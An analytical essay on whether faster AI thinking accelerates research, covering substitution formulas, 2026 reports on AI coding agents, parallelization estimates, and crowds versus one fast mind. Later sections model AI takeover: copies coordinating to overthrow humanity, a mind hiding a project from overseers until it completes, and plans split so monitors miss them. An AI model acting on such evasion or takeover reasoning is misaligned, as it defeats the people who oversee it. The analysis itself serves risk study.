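Amdahl's law treats waiting as fixed, but a researcher with more time to think may need fewer experiments. She can catch a bug before a run instead of after it, stop a hopeless run early or find a smaller test that answers the same question. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r).

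Y is the pace of progress, L is the amount of thinking and K is the computing available for experiments, all measured so that today's level is 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking, and r measures how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any lack of experiments. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1−a), so more thinking always helps, but by less and less. If r is negative, each input limits how much progress the other can produce.

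If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, then for negative r, L^r shrinks toward zero and Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/r). With a = 0.5 and r = −1, this ceiling is 2, so even unlimited thinking could only double the pace of progress. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is 32.

If only speed changes, then L = k, because the same researchers do k times as much thinking in each calendar hour.

| Speedup factor (k) | r = −1 | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 |
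|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

*How many times as fast research goes, with a = 0.5 and computing held fixed.*

The r = −1 column is exactly Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. The other columns show the speedup if thinking can replace some of the experiments. At k = 50, about the upper end of the present range, research goes 2 to 7 times as fast in every column. The value of r matters far more at k = 1 million, where the speedup ranges from twofold to a thousandfold.

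The weight a matters too, although writers discuss it less. If a company allocates its research budget well, a should roughly equal the share spent on thinking. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a weight of about two-thirds for computing, which leaves a third for thinking. With a = 1/3 and r = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

### Estimates of the parameter

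Economists' estimates of r for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. A 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval implies about −0.4 for American manufacturing. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks these numbers make AI research look more constrained than it is, and that its r is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Some of his reasons are about the data. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, and applying them to automated research means extrapolating to factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of r closer to 0. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that people eventually find ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. This usually takes years, but Davidson suggests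 that fast-thinking AIs could do it in days or weeks. Speed itself could therefore help here, if the new ways of working don't need lengthy trials.

Davidson also points out that a washing-machine factory has nothing like a small-scale experiment. An AI company can often test an idea on a small model, and as its algorithms improve, it can run more tests on the same chips. The usual objection is that only tests near the size of the largest models are informative. Researchers interviewed by Forethought gave this some support. One noted that training with human feedback may not improve a model as small as GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3, so a fast researcher with only small models might have wrongly rejected the idea. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

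Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r), which is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing.

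The elasticity was 2.58 when computed from raw computing power, which makes r about 0.6, but about zero when computed from the number of near-frontier experiments. An elasticity of zero means that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment near their size rose faster than pay, even while each unit of computing got cheaper.

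| Estimate | r | Gain at k = 50 | Gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' lowest | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| American manufacturing | −0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Davidson's range | −0.2 to 0 | 4.9 to 7.1 | 32 to no ceiling |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw computing | 0.6 | About 19 | No ceiling |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | Far below −1 | 1 | 1 |

*What published estimates imply if a = 0.5 and only speed changes.*

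So by the only direct estimates for AI companies, a 50-fold speedup in thinking could make research 19 times as fast or no faster at all. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but they acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the near-frontier result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive and cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio of one to three.

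### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined effort will start growing much faster. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect a larger speedup than this in mathematics and computer science, and a smaller one in drug development and particle physics.

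To show what faster progress would be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the century after 1925 into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The effect would be similar if history kept its normal pace but everybody were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This illustrates well what people would lose if everything except their own thinking sped up, but it isn't evidence about speed alone, because the paper's argument adds up all the thinking that AI systems do, whether they are fast or merely numerous.

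### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had begun to measure how much their own models helped with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported on the company's use of *coding agents*, models that write and run programs with little supervision. By mid-August, these agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the company's research organization. Until June, they had worked less than the people.

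If each agent did 25 hours of human-equivalent work per hour, agents would add nearly 80 days of labor for each day of human labor. Even with r = −0.2 and a = 0.5, research would then go more than five times as fast. OpenAI reports only that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, and it warns that overall progress probably lags behind its measures of activity.

Part of the explanation is that the agents depended on people. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If an agent does three hours' work in ten minutes and then waits two hours for an answer, it loses most of its speed advantage. High-level planning also made up very little of what the agents wrote, so people still chose the direction at human speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this with a formula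 like the one above, in which research tasks can only partly replace each other, so work that AI can't do holds back the rest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which would slow research further.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

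These percentages measure ability, so they would be the same if every agent took a week over each task. Speed can't explain much of the improvement since March either, because the leading models still write about as fast as they did then.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organizational investment.

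In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to disagree. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The index and his account could both be right if the help became important only in the autumn. Otherwise, a measured index is better evidence than an executive's judgment of what caused a success.

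The strongest sign of acceleration is in *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its record of this measure in November, using its own code as the text. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas for how loss falls with more computing would suggest a slowdown. The timing of the change fits the spread of coding agents, but better training data or a few good human ideas could also have caused it. Progress at predicting code also may not carry over to other subjects.

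Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI contributes enough to research to keep it accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points, and efficiency has recently grown in proportion to research effort. To sustain the acceleration, each added point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

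For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, up from roughly no effect at the start of the period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, and their September calculation predates METR's analysis, so it is weak evidence of where things stood by the end of the year.

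Scientists outside AI companies report smaller gains. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, this would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

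### Mathematics and the laboratory

Recent gains have been large in mathematics, where researchers don't need a laboratory to test an idea. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, an average of less than one a year, so the recent rate is more than 60 times higher.

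In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years for one person, even if each agent worked only at human speed. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), nobody knew in early October what the system did. The agents could find the system from the databases alone, but learning its function would take laboratory work, whereas a mathematical proof is finished once someone has checked it.

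Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. If people did supply the main idea, the 21 hours measure only how quickly the agents could search once they knew where to look.

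Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most skills are more like laboratory biology than mathematics. Programmers have left behind vast numbers of working programs that a model can learn from and test itself against. There is plenty of written advice on closing a business deal or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any record of the actual steps. Reed concludes that models will have to learn such skills by practicing in the real world, at the pace other people respond. He doubts that simulation can replace this practice, because customers and voters often haven't formed the preferences a simulation would need.

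His best example is his own record at Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He rarely gets to play, so he has weeks to plan every round and read other players' strategies. His plans stop matching the game after about five minutes. This is an informal test of extra thinking time with ability held fixed, and the extra time helped him little. But he could have studied his opponents beforehand, and a fast mind could revise its plan during the game while they considered their next move.

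### Speed, numbers and ability

The mathematical results came from models that had become better at mathematics, and companies could run many copies of them for a long time. The leading models of 2026 write at most modestly faster than their predecessors, which solved few such problems, so the results don't prove what fast thinking can do. Speed may explain why the results arrived within months once the models were good enough, but not why the models became good enough only in 2026.

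The company data have the same problem. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers got better agents, used more of them at once and had more computing for experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, but any of these changes could have raised it. The survey of scientists doesn't isolate the effect of speed either. A scientist might save seven hours a week because a model writes quickly or because it provides a method the scientist didn't know.

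Companies could separate these causes with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing, possibly using AI agents as the labor to save money. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomized computing budgets. Since OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed, a company could also vary speed alone. It could give some teams one standard agent per researcher, others one agent running 14 times as fast, and others 14 standard agents. Every team would get the same computing for experiments. If the teams with one fast agent per researcher made more progress than those with 14 standard ones, the difference would be the value of serial speed.

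## Can many slower people match one fast mind?

An agent that runs 14 times as fast as a standard one can do the work of 14 standard agents by switching between their tasks, but the 14 can't always do the fast agent's work, because some chains of thought can't be divided among them. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), writing that fast processors can simulate parallel ones "but not always the other way around". He therefore expects computing power to achieve more by making minds faster than by adding more minds.

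But a single fast mind would face eight billion people. What their numbers are worth depends on how well they can divide the work.

### Taking turns

Suppose a mind with k = 1,000 talks to a thousand people on the phone at once, and each expects a reply every ten seconds. In those ten seconds the mind has 10,000 subjective seconds, or ten per caller. If it needs five seconds to recall who the caller is from its notes, it has five left to think of a reply. A thousand ordinary people with one caller each would have the full ten seconds and wouldn't need notes. So for work that divides neatly, the crowd is slightly better.

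The fast mind can also give all its time to one caller. If that caller asks a crucial question, it can think about the answer for more than two and a half hours while the other 999 people wait ten seconds. A thousand people would have only those ten seconds to discuss the question, barely enough time for one of them to speak.

A crowd of slower people lacks what Yudkowsky calls *serial causal depth*, meaning room for events to happen one after another. He calculates that if people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A computer processor from 2013 performs about 10^14 steps in a day. Each step is far simpler than a remark, so we can't use this comparison to work out how fast a machine could think. But it does show that adding people doesn't add serial depth, since eight billion people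 talking at once would produce many more remarks without making any one conversation longer.

A crowd can shorten some chains by guessing ahead. Suppose a calculation takes two years, and the second half depends on the first only through 20 yes-or-no answers. Those answers have about a million possible combinations. While one person works through the first half, a million others can each start the second half from a different combination, and after a year one of them will have the right result. Liu and colleagues note that exchanging width for speed like this is common in complexity theory, but that the width required, here the number of people, usually grows exponentially. With 33 yes-or-no answers, there would be more combinations than people on Earth, and the calculation would still be only twice as fast.

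### The parallelization exponent

Most work is harder to divide than a thousand separate phone calls but easier to divide than a single chain of reasoning. Economists often describe the losses from dividing work with one number, the *parallelization exponent*, written λ. N workers together produce N^λ times as much as one worker. Nothing is lost if λ = 1, but if λ = 0.5, a hundred people produce only ten times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

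Estimates of λ for research vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 but warns that λ is hard to estimate for a whole economy, because slow progress may mean either that researchers duplicate work or that new ideas have become harder to find. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and got an average of about 0.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) interprets this as a sign that research effort is hard to parallelize. But the average covers research resources in general, and estimates that count labor tend to be higher.

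Greenblatt, who invented the three companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, has used a λ of 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of. At that value, 50 workers are worth about 5. He applied an even harsher penalty to AutomatedCorp, allowing it only a threefold gain from having 50 times the staff, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.28.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) implies an exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 for labor in AI research, based on self-described educated guesses. This isn't quite the same quantity, because part of the progress in the model comes from computing power.

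Greenblatt believes his 0.4 comes from studies of software engineering. Researchers in that field disagree even about whether λ is above or below 1. Two groups from ETH Zürich, led by Ingo Scholtes and Didier Sornette, studied open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Scholtes's group found that output per person fell as teams grew. Its 58 projects had more than 30,000 developers in total, according to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019). Sornette's group found that in most of its projects, doubling the team *more* than doubled the output.

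Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, reran both analyses and found that the answer depended mostly on the method. Sornette's method gave increasing returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while Scholtes's method gave decreasing returns in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set. Each method was also biased toward its own conclusion. Sornette's ignored periods in which the link between team size and output wasn't statistically significant, which removed many of the cases where the link was weak. Scholtes's included the first days of a project, when a small founding team may look extremely productive because it is uploading code it wrote long before. Correcting for both biases and using all the projects only halved the disagreement.

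It probably makes more sense to treat λ as varying with group size. A later study, summarized in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), found that output per person is generally lower in larger teams, but in some of the study's models it rose at first and peaked at 7 or 19 members. A few people can help each other a lot, and coordination becomes a burden mainly in larger teams.

Some machines gain much more from working in parallel than human teams do. In the Stockfish tests, parallel search got 82% of the benefit of extra time, which makes λ about 0.8. The processor threads share one memory, so they don't need to send positions to each other.

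### Eight billion people on one problem

By this formula, eight billion people working on one problem would equal a single person thinking about 9,000 times as fast if λ = 0.4, or about 8.5 million times as fast if λ = 0.7. The first figure is close to the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the second is close to the unadjusted ratio of clock rates. So a plausible-looking change in λ makes nearly as much difference as switching from the cautious estimate of machine speed to the extravagant one.

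| λ | What 50 people are worth | What 8 billion people are worth | People needed to match k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 96 | A million billion |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 9,100 | 32 million |
| 0.7 | 15 | 8.5 million | 19,000 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 27 million | 10,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 8 billion | 1,000 |

*The second and third columns give the equivalent speedup of one person.*

These numbers shouldn't be taken literally. If eight billion people were worth 8.5 million, they could finish one person's year of work in less than four seconds, which is too little time to read the instructions. The formula has no ceiling, because each doubling of the workforce adds the same percentage whatever its size. The evidence behind it comes from much smaller groups.

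In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticizes standard growth models for the same assumption. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the team, they won't succeed within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. He proposes that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. *Parallelization technology*, meaning better ways to divide work and combine the results, can raise the limit, but somebody has to develop it first. For example, a good simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes side by side. Trammell thinks hardly anyone has studied where the limit lies.

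The formula also assumes that everybody is working on the problem, which never happens. Yudkowsky lists some reasons. Most people aren't scientists or engineers, and most of those who are work on something else. They sleep, spend years in school learning what others already know, and have to explain their ideas in words. Somebody also has to grow food and look after children. If one person in 10,000 could drop everything to oppose a fast mind, there would be 800,000 of them, and the formula would give them a combined value between 230 and 14,000 for λ between 0.4 and 0.7. They could still match a mind with k = 1,000, but only if they knew what they were trying to prevent.

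### Kasparov versus the World

The most famous contest between one mind and a crowd is a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played "the World" over the internet. The two sides alternated, with one move every 24 hours, and anyone could vote on the World's moves. About 50,000 people took part, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four strong teenage players gave them public advice. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into a game, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning.

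In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen attributes the crowd's strength to good coordination. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World team that used a different system. This time one of the advisors, 15-year-old Irina Krush, read the public forum, collected the best ideas and built a public tree of moves and replies. People could see which lines others had already refuted and work on new ones. Krush's tree is an example of Trammell's parallelization technology. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.

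Voting helped too, although many of the votes were terrible. On one move, 2.4% of voters chose something illegal. But a position usually has about 30 possible moves, so if half the voters choose at random, each move gets less than 2% of the vote from them. If the other half follow the experts, their votes go to only one or two moves, and one of those wins easily.

Some players who commented on Nielsen's account doubt that the crowd mattered. One thinks the World's moves came from Krush and a few grandmasters, and thousands of others just followed their advice. He would bet on three clearly weaker grandmasters to beat Kasparov if they could analyze together for a day per move. Krush, however, said she had used many people's ideas. Kasparov also had help from other strong players and chess programs, and he read the World's forum during the game. Yudkowsky first cited Kasparov's win as evidence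 that minds combine poorly, but later added that the forum reading substantially weakens that evidence.

Kasparov was better than his opponents rather than faster, so this game supports only a very rough estimate about speed. His rating was 300 to 400 points above Krush's, and the chess engine Komodo needed about eight times as much thinking time to gain that many points. If the 5,000 voters raised the World's play from her level almost to his, they had about the same effect as an eightfold speedup, which makes λ about 0.24. This assumes that people gain from extra time as engines do, which nobody has shown.

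More recent crowds have done about as well or better. In 2024, Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, beat around 70,000 people in a game that took 29 days (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). The next year, about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, to a draw. That game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen said the World had played "very, very sound chess", if not the most enterprising kind (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

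Sound but unambitious play may be enough for people, because they only have to keep what they already control, while a fast mind has to win. But the champions in these games had only as much time as the crowd, and a fast mind could have the equivalent of years to think about each move.

### Groups of identical agents

AI agents allow a cleaner test of group size, because every member of a group can have the same ability. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a small language model 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs and speeding up programs for GPUs. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working separately. On four tasks, they also tried a single team of 100, which did worse than a team of 64 on all four and lost to the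 ten small teams by 8% to 30%.

They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts will score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

Working in a team raises μ because members share what they discover. Having several separate teams raises N. A single big team loses the second benefit because it makes only one attempt.

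The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. The best of ten thousand independent attempts beats the best of a hundred by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the best of eight billion beats the best of ten thousand by only about 2.5. So if people worked separately and kept the best plan, most of humanity would add very little. They would also have no automatic scorer to pick out the best plan, the same difficulty o1 had at the programming olympiad.

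In one of the experiments, adding a second agent helped much more than doubling one agent's thinking time. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, which is the same total working time as one agent for twelve, scored 5.4 points more than a single agent. The single agent seems to have run out of useful ideas, while a second agent could try another approach. This suggests that a fast mind can get stuck very quickly, though the result comes from only one task and one small model.

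The opposite happens in tasks where each step depends on the last. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites tests on PlanCraft, a planning task of this kind, in which every way of dividing the work among several agents reduced performance by 39% to 70%. It attributes this to handovers, in which each agent passes on only a summary and the next has to work out the rest again. If each hour of work takes ten minutes to write up and the next person needs twenty minutes to understand it, a relay of people takes one and a half times as long as one person working alone.

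For software development, which mixes both kinds of work, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents made each one more efficient at first, until the coordination overhead outgrew the benefit. Some studies of human programmers show roughly the same pattern.

### What people know and own

A crowd differs from one fast mind in more than speed, because its members are in different places and know different things. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is spread over millions of people, and no central planner could collect it all in time to use it. Prices let people respond to each other's knowledge without passing on the details.

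A fast mind would be a much better planner than the planners Hayek had in mind. If it could hold a thousand conversations at once, it could interview a million people for ten minutes each in a week. But it would have to persuade them to talk, and people often don't know what is worth mentioning. A night guard might notice a strange delivery truck at once, but he couldn't list in advance everything that would look strange. At that rate, interviewing all eight billion people would take about 150 years, and most of the answers would be out of date long before the interviews were finished.

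People can also check each other's work. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a plan is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A fast mind can go over its own reasoning 101 times, but it will probably overlook the same thing each time.

The same arithmetic works against the crowd if the question is misleading. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The arithmetic also assumes that people vote independently, but people in large groups talk to each other. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which large groups, both of people and of language models, tended to converge on one solution and stop exploring others. A bigger group may therefore become more confident without making better decisions.

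Checking a fast opponent is harder than checking a plan. Hutter suggests that people watching a sped-up society could record it and study the recordings in slow motion, but would fall further behind as they did. If there were only one fast mind, having many people watch it would help for a while. At k = 1,000, a thousand people could read everything it wrote as fast as it wrote it. But each would see only a thousandth of the text, and a plan might look harmless in every piece. To notice a connection between page 3 and page 90,000, someone has to know what is on both.

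People also have an advantage that doesn't depend on thinking well, because they already control the land, factories, weapons and courts. In a test of speed alone, the fast mind starts with one adult's savings. The owner of a warehouse can keep a much faster thinker out by locking the door. Humanity would also survive the loss of any one planner, or of a whole city, while a mind that runs on a single computer stops when someone cuts the power. It would have to fix that weakness before it could risk an open conflict.

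### How hard is it to act together?

Yudkowsky thinks adding more people helps surprisingly little. In his view, science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists grew vastly in the twentieth century, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He also wonders why a start-up with ten people often seems about as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand. One of his guesses is that an organization has room for only a few "heroes", and everyone else senses that those positions are taken.

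These are impressions, and he says himself that the sociology of science isn't his field. They have several possible explanations, which have different implications for a fast mind. If important discoveries have to build on earlier ones, extra people can't replace speed, and a fast mind has an advantage. If problems have simply become harder, the fast mind will find them harder too. And if scientific institutions waste most of their people's effort, as Yudkowsky suspects, people could become much more effective in an emergency by organizing themselves better. But they might not have time, because reorganizing a research institution is slow even when nobody is trying to stop it.

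Groups are also slow to agree. The World team needed a day to choose one chess move, although everyone on it wanted to win and could see the whole board. Governments facing a fast mind would disagree about what it was doing, whether it was dangerous and who should pay to stop it, and some might want to work with it. A single mind doesn't need to reach agreement with others, and it has no colleagues who could leak its secrets.

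### A thousand copies or a thousandfold speed

A thousand copies of a mind at normal speed do as much thinking as one mind with k = 1,000. By the formula, though, on a single project they are together only 126 times as productive as one copy if λ = 0.7, and 16 times if λ = 0.4. The fast mind would therefore be 8 to 63 times as productive as all the copies together, if the project consisted only of thinking. The copies would do better in negotiations with a thousand people, because each could deal with one person. They could also run in different places, so switching off one computer would stop only some of them.

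Copies should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that they can all begin with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training, so he expects a large one-time gain in how many can work together. But copies think alike, which is a weakness. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. A single fast mind has the same weakness, because it has more time to think but no one with a different view to challenge it.

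Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no faster or smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trains the first system with human-level ability could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and grow into the billions.

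People could switch off the servers, which Karnofsky agrees would make things harder for the copies. But he expects a large population of them to find a way around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent property and computers for them. He also assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other to do it. If they don't, they are hundreds of millions of separate workers, some of whom may help people defend themselves.

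This assumption about coordination matters more than the number of copies, since people would still greatly outnumber them at first. Suppose there are 300 million copies with λ = 0.7 and eight billion people with λ = 0.4. The copies are then worth about 860,000 and the people about 9,100, so the copies have more than 90 times the effective thinking power despite being less than a twentieth as numerous. If λ were the same for both sides, people would have more effective thinking power. These figures are as reckless an extrapolation as the earlier ones.

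## In which contests does the faster side win?

The third premise of the argument for speed is that a fast mind can carry out its plans before people respond. Whether it can depends largely on how long a move takes to work (E) and how long people take to decide on a reply (H).

### Moves and replies

A *decision cycle* is one round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the effect. Suppose that both sides wait to see what each move does before they choose the next, and that their moves take equally long to work. People then need E + H per cycle, and a mind of the same ability that thinks k times as fast needs E + H/k. For every move people make, the fast mind makes

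M = (E + H)/(E + H/k).

This is Amdahl's law again, with deciding as the part that speeds up. As k grows, M approaches 1 + H/E but never exceeds it.

| Kind of move | E | H | M at k = 50 | M at k = 1,000 | Limit of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to a computer | 1 millisecond | 1 hour | 50 | 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| Message to an office | 1 minute | 1 day | 48 | 590 | 1,400 |
| Two-day delivery | 2 days | 1 day | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
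| Construction job | 90 days | 1 week | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

*How many moves the fast side makes for each move people make. The times are illustrative.*

When E is a millisecond, as in high-frequency trading, the faster side could in principle make millions of moves before people reply once. But a mind with k = 1,000 needs 3.6 seconds to give each move an hour's worth of thought, so it would make only 1,000 moves per reply. To make millions, it would have to plan the moves beforehand or choose them with hardly any thought.

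When E is 90 days and H is a week, the fast side gets at most about 8% more moves, however large k is. Its speed mainly gives it more time to think about each move. During a 90-day move, a mind with k = 1,000 has almost 250 subjective years to plan the next one, while people have 90 days. If planning resembles chess, the extra time improves the fast side's moves, but each doubling of thinking time helps less than the one before.

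People can still lose a slow contest by taking too long to decide. A government that takes a year to decide on each reply lets its opponent make about five 90-day moves for each of its own. Almost all of that disadvantage would remain at k = 50, so the government would gain far more by deciding faster than by slowing the mind down.

The formula also assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose people need a time D to notice a plan, then H to decide what to do, then R for their response to take effect. The plan finishes first if

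E < D + H + R.

If people notice a 90-day project after ten days, deliberate for a week and need a day to shut it down, they stop it on day 18. If the mind hides the same project for four months, it finishes a month before anyone begins to deliberate. The speedup factor k doesn't appear in this condition. Speed would help with a slow plan mainly by giving the mind more time to think of a good cover story.

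### Reflexes in StarCraft and Dota

Video games were the first well-known contests in which machines played skilled people without taking turns. In StarCraft II, both players build economies and armies at the same time, and professionals issue several commands a second. In matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019, its program AlphaStar beat each of two professionals five games to none. DeepMind pointed out that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

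Critics replied that comparing average action rates was misleading. Many of a professional's clicks are redundant, while AlphaStar wasted few, and in battles it briefly exceeded 1,000 actions a minute with inhuman precision. It could also see everything in its units' view at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use the camera, though that version had trained for only a week. Later in 2019, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It still placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

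OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, raised the same dispute. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. OpenAI had lengthened the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds in 2018 and saw no sign that this changed how it played. Critics also objected that the program received exact data from the game instead of looking at a screen, and that its five characters coordinated instantly. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions two games to none.

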